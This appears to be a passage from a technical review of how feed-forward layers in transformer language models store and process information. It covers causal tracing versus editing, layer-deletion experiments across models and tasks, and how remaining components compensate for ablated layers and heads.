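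### Where tracing points and where editing works

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the connection directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If a layer stores a fact, editing that layer should work best, and the best layer for each fact should match the tracing results. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward layers by restoring five adjacent ones at a time, then used ROME to edit the fact at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved.

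The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there (a correlation of −0.13), though in most layers the correlation was near zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods usually target. Edits within that range still changed those facts.

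ROME averaged above 96% at every layer they edited except the last, so success had little room to vary between facts. This ceiling effect probably doesn't explain the result, which also held for other measures of success, a second model and other editing methods. They also tried variants of the task that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or forcing the correct answer on a noisy prompt. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. They tested only short factual prompts in English, on models no larger than GPT-J.

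Hase and colleagues think causal tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact, while editing shows where a change can override the model's original output. They do not conclude that tracing is wrong. To explain their result, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," which is close to the conjecture of Meng and colleagues that middle layers are interchangeable. The result is therefore stronger evidence against confirming a fact's location by editing it than against the idea that feed-forward layers store facts.

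### A layer whose work mostly disappears

Besides promoting particular tokens, feed-forward layers affect how much each word of the context influences the vector at a given position. They can't move information between positions, but attention has already mixed information from several tokens into the vector that a feed-forward layer receives. The layer can amplify one part of this mixture and leave another unchanged.

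In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) measured how much feed-forward layers change the contributions of context tokens. They split the vector at each position into a sum of one part per context token and a constant, and took the length of each token's part as its contribution. They measured change as one minus the rank correlation between the contributions before and after the feed-forward layer, so 0 would mean that the ranking did not change. The average over layers was 0.21 in BERT and 0.15 in GPT-2. The pairs of tokens whose connection grew most were often fragments of one word or words in a fixed expression. How often two tokens occur together explained little of this growth.

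Most of the change then disappears. In most layers, the feed-forward layer adds its output to a vector more than twice as long, so the old mixture outweighs the new one. The next normalization step removes more of the change. Feed-forward outputs have unusually large values in a few dimensions, and normalization multiplies those dimensions by small learned factors. When the researchers ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest factors, the feed-forward layers' average effect on mixing fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2, so nearly all of the effect in GPT-2 was in dimensions that normalization shrinks.

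A feed-forward layer can thus do measurable work that has little net result, at least for this aspect of its role. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that this points to redundancy in the transformer. Cancellation isn't redundancy, however, because it doesn't show that another component could make the same change. The cancellation may also be less complete than it appears. BERT normalizes the running sum itself, whereas GPT-2 normalizes only the copy that the next attention or feed-forward layer reads. The large values stay in GPT-2's residual stream, and a later layer with different factors could still use them. (This is also separate from the way late feed-forward layers can erase other components' contributions to the predicted token's score.)

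### Are neurons the right unit?

The key-value account treats neurons as the natural parts of a feed-forward layer, but a typical input activates hundreds of them in every layer. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, argues that a prediction depends on only a few dozen components, and that larger counts come from how researchers add up contributions. His main model has the architecture of GPT-2 small, with 36,864 feed-forward neurons. He divides each attention head into 64 channels, each of which scales one fixed output vector as a neuron does. Neurons and channels together make 46,080 components. He then computes each component's direct effect and counts how many components, starting with the largest effect, are needed to reach 90% of the total.

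The median count is 23,971 if the total is the sum of absolute values, but 53 if it is the signed sum, in which negative effects offset positive ones. The difference is so large because the negative effects typically add up to about twenty times the signed sum.

The same figure raises a problem for the smaller count. If the negative effects are twenty times the net score, the positive ones must be about twenty-one times the net score. The top 53 components then supply only about 4% of all the positive effects, and negative effects cancel the rest. Oskin regards the cancelled part as overhead, such as keeping information in the residual stream organised. The accounting can't show this, because it would look the same if all the positive components mattered equally.

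He therefore also intervened on the components. Removing the 13 with the largest direct effects was typically enough to change the predicted token, while removing random ones rarely changed it. He also searched for small sets of components that could produce the prediction when he zeroed all the others at that position. The median set size was eight, and eight random components never produced the prediction in any of 115 cases. However, the model ran normally at other positions, and the search used the known answer to decide which components to keep. Searches from different starting points often found different sets, and about a fifth of the pairs of sets had no component in common. If a component belongs to such a set, it can help produce the token, but the intact model may not depend on it.

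Oskin supports part of the key-value account of single neurons and revises the rest. When he read a key through the vocabulary, as if it were at the end of the model, he identified only 7% of the eight tokens that most activate a neuron, compared with 1.6% by chance. Comparing the key with the average vector that each token produces at that layer raised the figure to 58.9%. Accuracy fell below chance further down the list, and tokens that form a recognisable category accounted for only a little over a quarter of what activates a neuron. Values were also hard to interpret by themselves, because what a neuron contributes depends about as much on when it fires as on its weights. By looking at the predictions each component contributed to, he could name what 48% of the components write. The names were mostly grammatical categories such as negated auxiliary verbs, whereas annotators in the 2022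 study had classed most concepts as semantic.

It is also unclear whether feed-forward layers contribute the most to predictions. Attention accounts for 27% of the components behind a prediction if we count channels and 45% if we count whole heads. Feed-forward neurons make up between two-thirds and three-quarters of the components in the small sufficient sets, which is less than their 80% share of all the components counted. The ranking by direct effect also favours late layers. It gives the later half of the model about twice the contribution of the earlier half, yet removing the top 16 components from either half changed a similar share of predictions (32% and 29%).

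The overall pattern, that a small set of components is sufficient, held in twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters. Oskin left out models that run attention and feed-forward layers side by side, and he measured confident predictions, which depend on fewer components than uncertain ones.

His editing results fit those of Hase and colleagues. A vector he wrote into the residual stream before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the end of the model, while one written in the last third kept up to eight-tenths. An edit's success can therefore depend heavily on the layer for reasons unrelated to where the model stored the original fact.

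### From use to replaceability

A neuron's activation and value vector together give its exact direct effect on a prediction, and tracing can show that later components use what a layer wrote. This is good evidence about the component's role in the intact model. But it doesn't show what the other components would do if this one were removed, because models with the same readings could respond very differently.

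Suppose neuron A fires on text about France and promotes "Paris". Neuron B, in a later layer, has a key that also matches text about France but points away from A's value. While A is active, its output lowers B's dot product below zero, so B doesn't fire. If we remove A, B fires and promotes "Paris" instead. A second model has the same neuron A, with the same key, value, activation and direct effect, but it has no neuron B and can't replace A without retraining.

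The weights contain the relevant information, since a researcher could compare B's key with A's value. But GPT-2 small has more than 600 million pairs of neurons in different layers, and the response may involve many neurons or attention heads together. Even someone who knew every direct effect couldn't predict the response from them. When Oskin removed the 4, 16 or 64 components with the largest direct effects, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of those effects, because the remaining components made up the rest.

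These methods can show even less about whether a model could replace a component through retraining. A trained model's weights record one solution that training found, and we can't learn from reading them whether training would have found another if a component had been missing. The editing experiments come closest, since they show that many different layers can be made to supply a given fact. But they change one fact at a time in a model that keeps all its layers. The direct test is to train a model without feed-forward layers from the start.

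## Deleting feed-forward layers from trained models

Deleting a feed-forward layer from a trained model is equivalent to zero-ablating the whole layer, usually at every position in the text. It requires no training and little new code.

Much of the evidence comes from engineers trying to make models smaller and faster. They usually report benchmark scores or perplexity, not the effect on a single prediction. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

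### Feed-forward layers compared with attention layers

He, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Transformers?*, deleted layers of each kind from several open models without retraining them. To choose the layers, they ran 256 passages of web text through the model and compared the residual stream just before a layer, $X$, with the stream just after it, $Y = X + f(X)$, where $f(X)$ is the layer's output. Each layer's importance score was

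$$S = 1 - \cos(X, Y)$$

A low score means the layer hardly changes the direction of the stream. They ranked the layers of each kind once, then deleted the lowest-scoring ones in a single step.

The table gives average percentage accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. Random guessing would score about 37.5%.

| Layers deleted | Llama-2-13B, feed-forward | Llama-2-13B, attention | Mistral-7B, feed-forward | Mistral-7B, attention |
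|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.2 | 68.2 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 66.9 | 68.5 | 66.9 | 69.9 |
| 8 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 53.4 | 69.8 |

The gap was even wider in Llama-2-70B, which has 80 layers of each kind. It scored 73.8 without 32 of its attention layers, the same as without four of them, but only 55.7 without 32 of its feed-forward layers. The journal version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar tolerance in Llama-3-70B, whose performance fell by 1.8% when it lost half its attention layers. The paper describes the drop in performance from removing feed-forward layers as catastrophic.

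The comparison is less one-sided if we count weights instead of layers. According to the model sizes in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (Lei, He and colleagues, 2025), sixteen feed-forward layers in Mistral-7B hold about 2.8 billion weights and sixteen attention layers about 0.7 billion. Deleting four feed-forward layers therefore removes about as many weights as deleting sixteen attention layers. In a separate comparison on four of the eight benchmarks, He and colleagues report an average of 64.5 after the feed-forward deletion and 63.4 after the attention deletion, so deleting feed-forward layers did no more damage for the same number of weights. In Llama-2-13B, where a feed-forward layer has about twice as many weights as an attention layer, deleting attention still did less damage. Scores fell by 2.1 points when sixteen attention layers were deleted and by 6.3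 when eight feed-forward layers were deleted.

That separate comparison also shows that the largest loss in the table, 53.4, is not a reliable estimate of how much Mistral-7B lost. Without eight feed-forward layers, the model averages 61.9 in that comparison but only 46.0 in the scores behind the table, on the same four benchmarks. In both sets of figures, removing attention lowers scores less than removing feed-forward layers.

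### The deleted layers were chosen to be safe

These results are for the layers that looked least important, so they don't show how much deleting a typical layer would reduce performance. When He and colleagues removed randomly chosen attention layers from Mistral-7B, the average score on four benchmarks was 61.5 with four layers removed, 49.6 with eight and 39.4 with twelve. When they chose the layers by similarity, the averages were 67.0, 66.9 and 64.8, so the claim that attention layers are redundant is true of a particular set of them.

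The choice could matter even more for feed-forward layers. Another score compared $X$ with the layer's own output $f(X)$, leaving out the rest of the stream. Deleting the four feed-forward layers that this score ranked lowest reduced the average to 31.2, about what guessing would give on those four benchmarks. Deleting four layers chosen by the original score did little damage, leaving the average at 64.5.

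The original score is better at finding layers a model can spare, but it doesn't measure how much the model uses them. If a layer's output is at right angles to the stream, the score is 0.005 when the output is a tenth as long as the stream and 0.29 when they are the same length, whatever the output contains. A short output could still change a prediction if it pointed in a direction that a later layer or the unembedding matrix is sensitive to.

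In the journal version, He and colleagues found that attention layers already look redundant in randomly initialized models, so low scores don't always result from training. They attribute the redundancy partly to the small size of attention outputs. In the 2024 study, they also tracked scores during the training of MAP-Neo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. Attention scores stayed low and changed slowly, while feed-forward scores gradually rose. This suggests that training increases the effect of feed-forward layers on the residual stream, but it doesn't show what that effect is for.

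### First, middle and last layers

An appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports what its authors believed was the first test of deleting layers from transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused a "nearly imperceptible increase in perplexity". The experiment repeated one from 2016 on ResNets, image-recognition networks whose layers also add their outputs to a running total. The first layer was unusually important in that experiment too.

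In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted whole layers, both attention and feed-forward parts, from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also swapped the order of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, they measured how much the output probabilities changed and how often the top prediction stayed the same.

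The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy under these interventions, evidently excluding those on the first layer. Deleting or swapping that layer was catastrophic, and the models spread their predictions over many tokens instead of settling on one wrong answer. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia but largely preserved GPT-2's predictions. In the middle of the models, swapping did less harm than deleting. A middle layer can therefore be useful even when it runs slightly too early or too late, so part of the harm from deletion comes from losing the layer's output, not only from disturbing the order of computation.

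Lad and colleagues think the first layer extends the embedding. This is easiest to see in Pythia, where each layer's attention and feed-forward parts run in parallel. The first feed-forward layer reads only the current token's embedding, so its output is a fixed function of that token, and every later layer learned its weights with that output present. They suggest several reasons why GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and probably encourages redundancy, and each of its layers has fewer parameters. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

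Deleting a whole layer is also an imperfect test of its feed-forward part. If the layer's attention and feed-forward outputs partly cancelled, removing both could do less harm than removing one. In He and colleagues' study, Mistral-7B scored 67.1 without four whole layers and 66.9 without four feed-forward layers, so deleting attention as well did no additional harm. However, the study ranked layers separately for each procedure, so the two sets of four may differ.

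Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, separated the two parts of the last layer of Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. They had deleted single layers of the model and found that the first few and the last mattered most. The importance of the last layer surprised them, because they had argued mathematically that deeper layers should be more redundant. On 100 samples of text from books, perplexity was as follows:

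| Deleted from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| Feed-forward | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

So almost all of the damage came from losing the feed-forward part. Men and colleagues propose that the last feed-forward layer works as part of the classifier that turns the final vector into token scores. Its position also matters because no later layer can compensate for its removal, so only the final normalization can soften the loss. Removing a feed-forward output of the same size and direction from an earlier layer might do less damage.

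Newer results also show that deleting the first layer is especially damaging, but they show that tolerance of single deletions does not extend to larger ones. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, a 24-layer model in which 18 layers replace standard attention with a mechanism that needs less computation. In each of five trials, they deleted six random layers, including their feed-forward parts. The intact model had a perplexity of 7.6. Perplexity rose to 204,370 in the one trial that deleted the first layer. It averaged about 350 in the others, which is still a severe decline in performance.

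*More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures by depth for feed-forward layers alone. Lee tested Gemma-4-12B, a 48-layer model that turns small image patches into tokens, on locating a liver lesion in CT scans. Lee set feed-forward outputs to zero at the image tokens only, in three neighbouring layers at a time, and measured the loss on 80 correct answers. The intact model's loss was 0.653.

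| Layers | Change in loss | Answers that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 4–6 | +0.621 | 80 of 80 |
| 10–12 | +0.082 | 58 of 80 |
| 13–15 | +0.011 | 38 of 80 |
| 16–18 | +0.026 | 41 of 80 |
| 19–21 | +0.044 | 49 of 80 |
| 22–24 | +0.040 | 43 of 80 |
| 28–30 | −0.045 | 23 of 80 |
| 40–42 | +0.377 | 80 of 80 |

In this 2026 model too, removing middle layers does less harm than removing early or late ones, and the pattern holds when only feed-forward layers are removed. Zeroing layers 28–30 even improved most of the answers. The model had no special training for this task, so some of its layers may have been adding information that did not help with medical images. Lee tested one task and warns that the results do not show that these layers are unused in general.

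### The same deletion on different tasks

An average over benchmarks can hide a loss that falls almost entirely on a few of them, and testing on a single benchmark can miss it. Deleting eight feed-forward layers from Llama-2-13B lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, only from 55.1 to 54.5, but lowered its accuracy on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, from 80.7 to 63.4. He and colleagues found a sharper contrast in Llama-2-70B, which scored 68.7 on MMLU and 84.0 on BoolQ with four feed-forward layers deleted. With sixteen deleted, its MMLU score rose slightly to 69.1, while its BoolQ score fell to 53.6, close to guessing.

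The difference can be larger when the model has to write an answer instead of choosing one. Men and colleagues deleted whole layers amounting to 27% of Llama-2-7B. Its MMLU score fell from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which tests summarization of news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. But the larger Llama-2-13B kept most of its XSum score (17.6, down from 23.5) after losing about a quarter of its parameters in the same way.

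Removing attention layers also does more harm when inputs are long. In one of He and colleagues' tests, a version of Llama-2-7B adapted for long texts sorted bank customers' questions into 77 categories, given 2,000 to 14,000 tokens of examples. Average accuracy was 65.6 for the intact model, 48.0 without eight attention layers and 39.0 without eight feed-forward layers. Removing feed-forward layers still did more harm, but removing eight attention layers lowered the average by 17.6 points, compared with 0.1 for Llama-2-13B on the ordinary benchmarks. The two models differ, so input length may not explain the entire change.

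The usual order reverses in a model built for search. A dense retriever turns each query and each document into a single vector and ranks documents by how close their vectors are to the query's. Lei and colleagues tested E5-Mistral, a dense retriever based on Mistral-7B. They chose which layers to delete using the same similarity score and the same kind of web text as the 2024 study, and did not retrain the model. The table shows the model's average score on 13 search datasets, where 100 would be a perfect ranking.

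| Layers deleted | Feed-forward | Attention | Whole layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 57.2 | 54.3 | 23.8 |
| 16 | 24.7 | 2.7 | 12.9 |

Deleting sixteen attention layers left the retriever almost useless, although they hold only a quarter as many weights as sixteen feed-forward layers. On two of the datasets, both for fact-checking, the retriever did slightly better without eight of its feed-forward layers.

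Lei and colleagues attribute the reversal to the different demands of the two tasks. A language model predicts one token at a time and can often rely on the words just before it. A retriever has to combine the meaning of a whole text into one vector, which it does through attention. This explanation is plausible, but their deletion results don't test it directly, because additional training also gave E5-Mistral different weights from Mistral-7B.

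The reversal shows a limit of the similarity score. Lei and colleagues report that the score selects feed-forward layers for deletion in largely the same order in Mistral-7B and E5-Mistral. Yet deleting eight of these layers seriously harmed the language model but only slightly harmed the retriever. Evidently, how much a layer changes the residual stream on ordinary web text can't predict how much a particular task depends on that change.

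The choice of measure matters even when the task stays the same. In Borobia and colleagues' hybrid model, deleting the six standard attention layers with their feed-forward parts raised perplexity to 625, while deleting six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average. Average benchmark accuracy was almost identical, at 21.0% and 20.6%. Both versions were close to guessing, so accuracy could fall no further and didn't reflect how much more the random deletions had damaged the model's predictions.

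### The same deletion at different tokens

Because a feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately, an experimenter can delete it at some positions and keep it at others. Lee did this with layers 19–21 of Gemma-4-12B. Zeroing their feed-forward outputs at the image tokens raised the loss by 0.044 and made 49 of 80 answers worse. Doing the same at the text tokens raised the loss by 0.678 and made all 80 worse.

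Image tokens made up nearly nine-tenths of a typical prompt, so the model could lose the feed-forward outputs at most positions with little harm. Zeroing the outputs at every token raised the loss by 0.696, and nearly all of that increase came from the text tokens. One likely reason is that the answer consists of text tokens, so only feed-forward outputs at text positions can affect it directly.

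Among text tokens, the harm from deleting a feed-forward layer also varies with what the layer is doing. Balogh (2026) studied the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*. Seven of the layer's 3,072 neurons are active for most tokens. Another, neuron 2123, fires for 0.5% of tokens when all seven are active and for 94.7% when none of them is.

Balogh used the seven neurons to sort tokens into groups. Removing the whole feed-forward layer raised perplexity by 10.1% when all seven were active and by 43.3% when they were inactive. Average loss rose by 0.10 and 0.36, respectively. The layer's output vector was also about 2.8 times as long in the second group.

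These figures do not show that neuron 2123 causes the difference. The experiment removed all 3,072 neurons at once, and the eight that Balogh singled out may only indicate which kind of token the layer is processing. He interprets the layer's output as noise when all seven neurons are active, because it then makes the correct token slightly less likely. The 10.1% rise in perplexity is hard to reconcile with that interpretation, since removing mere noise should not make predictions worse on average.

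A single average for the layer would hide this variation between kinds of token, and would depend on how common each kind was in the test text. The same is true of Llama-2-7B's last feed-forward layer. Removing it raised perplexity by 62.5% on a sample of books, but we can't tell from that average whether every token became harder to predict or a minority became much harder.

### What a deletion result leaves open

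A drop in performance after a deletion shows that this model, with its remaining weights unchanged, depended on the layer for this test, but not which function the model lost. If BoolQ accuracy falls to 53.6, the model may no longer understand the passage, or it may only have begun to favour one of the two answers.

Formatting can cause similar confusion. He and colleagues show how a Mistral model trained for mathematics answered a question about selling eggs. With ten attention layers removed, the model still reached the correct answer of 18 dollars but didn't present it in the required format. With twelve removed, it got the arithmetic wrong. A scoring program that looks for the answer in a fixed format could mark both outputs as failures, although only the second contains a mistake in reasoning.

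A small drop in performance does not show that the deleted layer was idle, since later layers might have compensated for its absence. In Llama-2-7B, for example, the apparent importance of the last attention layer depended on whether the last feed-forward layer was present. I converted Men and colleagues' perplexities to average loss to compare the two cases. Deleting the attention layer from the intact model raised the loss by only 0.007. Deleting it after the feed-forward layer had been removed raised the loss by a further 0.079, about twelve times as much. The attention output therefore carried information that could affect the prediction, even though removing it had little effect while the feed-forward layer was there.

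The retriever shows a much larger gap between separate and joint deletions. Deleting eight feed-forward layers lowered its score by 1.9 points and deleting eight attention layers lowered it by 4.8, but deleting eight whole layers lowered it by 35.3. Some of this gap may come from ranking the layers separately for each type of deletion, which could have selected different layers. Even so, the sum of the two smaller losses, 6.7 points, would have badly underestimated the loss from deleting whole layers.

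A layer that a model can almost do without when answering can still strongly influence what it learns. Lee fine-tuned Gemma-4-12B on the lesion task while blocking the gradient (the training signal) that passes backwards through the feed-forward outputs of layers 19–21 at image tokens. This did not change how the model computed its answers. Over four training runs, the final loss averaged 0.296, compared with 0.336 under ordinary training. The benefit disappeared when Lee kept the layers below these three fixed, so the feed-forward outputs were apparently interfering with how the lower layers learned.

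A layer may be replaceable through further training even if deleting it severely damages a finished model. When Lei and colleagues deleted sixteen feed-forward layers from the finished E5-Mistral, its score fell from 59.1 to 24.7. When they deleted the same number from the original Mistral-7B and then trained it for search, it scored 55.3, compared with 56.1 for a complete model with the same training.

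## Comparing contribution with ablation in the same model

When deleting a layer causes only a small loss, the layer may have been idle, or the rest of the model may have compensated for it. The layer's direct effect helps to distinguish these cases, because an idle layer can't have been raising the predicted token's score. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues compared direct effect with ablation effect for every attention and feed-forward layer of one language model. They named the compensation they found the Hydra effect, after the monster whose heads grow back.

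### Direct effect against ablation effect, layer by layer

Their model has 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and has the same design as Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. It was trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts that it could complete correctly, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

For each prompt, they computed every layer's direct effect on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. They then resample-ablated one layer at a time at the last position and measured the ablation effect, averaging over 15 replacement prompts because results from single replacements varied widely. They also recomputed the later layers' direct effects in the ablated run to find out which had changed in response.

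Direct effects and ablation effects were poorly correlated in all but the late layers, and the direct effect was larger for most prompts and layers. Early layers were the exception, with almost no direct effect but large ablation effects, as in the relay circuit. Very late layers acted almost entirely through their direct effect, because few layers come after them. In the layers between, removing a layer lowered the top token's logit by much less than the layer had been adding.

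In one example, the researchers ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then added substantially more to the top token's score. The other attention layers hardly changed. Several feed-forward layers had been lowering the score, and they now lowered it less. Two or three examples prove little, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, so they repeated the analysis for every layer and prompt. They measured compensation by adding up the changes in all later layers:

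$$R_c = \sum_{j\ \text{after}\ c} \left( D_j^{\text{ablated}} - D_j \right)$$

This is the same $R_c$ as before, apart from any change in the final normalization. A straight line fitted for each attention layer to predict compensation from direct effect worked best at layer 23, where direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, and in the middle layers compensation restored about 70% of the lost score.

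The 92% describes how predictable the compensation was, and the 70% how large it was. With a slope of 0.7, removing a layer with a direct effect of 2.0 would lower the score by 0.6, as in the backup and eraser circuits. The slope varies with depth, so ablation can rank layers incorrectly. If it were 0.7 everywhere, ablation would understate every layer's contribution by the same proportion and preserve the ranking. But removing a layer near the end with the same direct effect, and nothing after it to compensate, would lower the score by the full 2.0, making that layer look more than three times as important. McGrath and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually incomplete, since this leaves automated searches based on ablation with some signal.

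The 70% figure doesn't apply to the deletion experiments, which remove a layer at every position. Here the researchers changed only the last position, so the vectors at "Honus Wagner" remained intact and a later attention layer could still fetch information about him.

### Late feed-forward layers suppress the leading token

The compensation has two parts. In the Hydra effect proper, another attention layer raises the top token's score more than it did before the ablation. The second part involves late feed-forward layers, which often lower the top token's score in the intact model. When an attention layer that promotes this token is missing, they lower it less. McGrath and colleagues call this behaviour erasure.

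The balance between the attention and feed-forward responses changes with depth. After an early layer is ablated, changes in later attention layers play the larger part. By layer 22, the feed-forward response predicts the total better, and at layer 23 nearly all of the response comes from feed-forward layers. So the 92%, the study's most striking figure, comes from a layer where the feed-forward layers subtracted less and almost no other attention layer contributed more.

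This difference is decisive for replaceability, because a layer that merely erases less after the ablation supplies nothing that the missing layer used to supply. Only the attention response might replace the missing layer without retraining, and the evidence for that is limited to one token's score. The ablated layer may also have written features that later layers use for other purposes. McGrath and colleagues point out that they would need to ablate several layers together to learn whether the responding layer restores those features too.

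Erasure also makes it harder to interpret feed-forward layers from their weights. Part of what a late layer does may depend on which token currently ranks highest, regardless of what the text is about, so a description of the text that activates the layer could miss this dependence.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a related pattern much earlier in the network. They compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so if the two outputs were equally long, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart did not show this opposition.

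Feed-forward layers do most of this correction. Their outputs opposed both the attention output just before them and the previous feed-forward output, while attention outputs tended to reinforce one another. When the researchers scaled a layer's output up or down, the next layer's opposition grew or shrank almost in proportion. This is good evidence that the next layer responds to that output rather than opposing it by coincidence.

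The correction is selective. To see which parts of a layer's output the next layer cancels, Patrawala and colleagues approximated the next layer by a linear function. If a small change $\Delta$ to its input lies along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, what remains afterwards is

$$\Delta + \lambda\Delta = (1+\lambda)\,\Delta$$

Where there was correction, the strongest directions in a layer's output clustered around $\lambda$ values of about −1 and 0.5. At −1 the next layer removes the change entirely, and at 0.5 it amplifies the change by half. Ablating the part near −1 would leave almost no trace after one more layer, although that layer could have used it. This is erasure in the residual stream generally, and it need not affect the top token's score as the late erasers do.

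### Does anything compensate for a missing feed-forward layer?

Feed-forward layers help compensate for missing attention layers, but McGrath and colleagues don't establish whether feed-forward layers receive more or less compensation than attention layers when they are missing themselves. They ablated every feed-forward layer and found that direct and ablation effects disagree for both types of layer. But they fitted the regression only for attention layers, so the slopes, the 92% and the 70% don't apply to feed-forward layers. For those, the paper plots direct effect against compensation but gives no fitted line or percentage.

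A single percentage would also be hard to interpret because it would combine two different responses. An eraser with a direct effect of −1.4 lowers the top token's score, so other layers would compensate for its removal by suppressing the token more. After the removal of a feed-forward layer that promotes the token, they would compensate by raising its score.

The architecture doesn't determine whether the model can do without a component either. If an attention layer is removed, a later one can still attend to the same earlier tokens. A later feed-forward layer can't access other tokens, but it still receives the missing layer's input at its own token position, unless another layer has erased it. It could then repeat the computation if its weights happen to implement something similar.

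When Oskin removed sets of components, the predicted token's score fell by only about half the sum of their direct effects, which is indirect evidence that compensation does occur. Most of the removed components were probably feed-forward neurons, but the sets also included parts of attention heads, so the result can't be separated into an effect for each type.

Patrawala and colleagues also removed a whole layer's output, attention and feed-forward together, from the next layer's input. The next layer then stopped opposing the missing vector and wrote something that pointed partly in its direction, especially in the earlier layers. This looks like compensation, but the experiment doesn't separate attention from feed-forward, and it measures direction in the residual stream, not a token's score. The researchers also warn that such a large change puts the model in a state that never occurs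 in normal use.

### Compensation for single attention heads

Removing an entire layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda asked whether the results would be clearer for single attention heads and ordinary text. They measure self-repair as the change in the correct next token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which is equivalent to $R_c$. In their hypothetical example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3.

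Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens from the Pile, the text collection it was trained on, and resample-ablated one head at a time. Many heads had a positive average direct effect, but ablating them caused a smaller average loss, which is partial repair. The same pattern appeared in other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, and even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. Because of Pythia's parallel design, no component comes after those last-layer heads, so the repair must come from the rescaling in the final normalization. They estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

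Results for single heads were also irregular. The paper plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M. Two of these heads showed repair on average, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens there was almost none, and on others the correct token's score rose after the ablation. Another head had substantial direct effects, but they had no clear relationship to loss. The paper concluded that no rule such as "later components restore 70% of every late head" could hold, and that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the repair.

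One mechanism they identified is erasure by individual neurons. They ablated a head just before the final feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where that layer compensated most. For each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to the compensation. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's score in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. But the whole layer almost always raised the correct token's score. A feed-forward layer can therefore contain erasing neurons even when its total direct effect is positive, and measuring whole layers, as the Hydra study did, would not reveal them.

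A few neurons can do much of the compensating. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in Llama-7B, the most compensating of the 11,008 neurons in the final feed-forward layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined, which were those where that effect was largest. The largest of 11,008 changes is bound to be sizeable, so this doesn't mean that a few neurons account for the whole response. About 40% of neurons in the layers they studied changed slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled out. The neurons that compensated most also varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most compensating on more than 16% of the tokens, so there is no fixed set of compensating neurons that a researcher could find once and then switch off.

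These experiments ablated only attention heads, so their results, too, concern how feed-forward neurons compensate for the missing heads, not what happens when the neurons themselves are removed.

### Suppression, backup and model size

More recent work separates the sources of compensation exactly, at least for one task. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the kind of sentence in which a model has to choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John". They zero-ablated the attention heads that retrieve the correct name and divided the compensation into three parts:

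$$R_c = R_{\text{release}} + R_{\text{backup}} + R_{\text{norm}}$$

The first part comes from copy-suppression heads, which attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower that name's score. They are the attention counterpart of the feed-forward erasers. The backup part is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and the last part is the effect of the final normalization.

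In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten most important retrieval heads triggered 0.97 logits of compensation. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker copy suppression and 0.51 from backup, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization. The copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41 logits in the intact model, so the ablation eliminated most of their effect.

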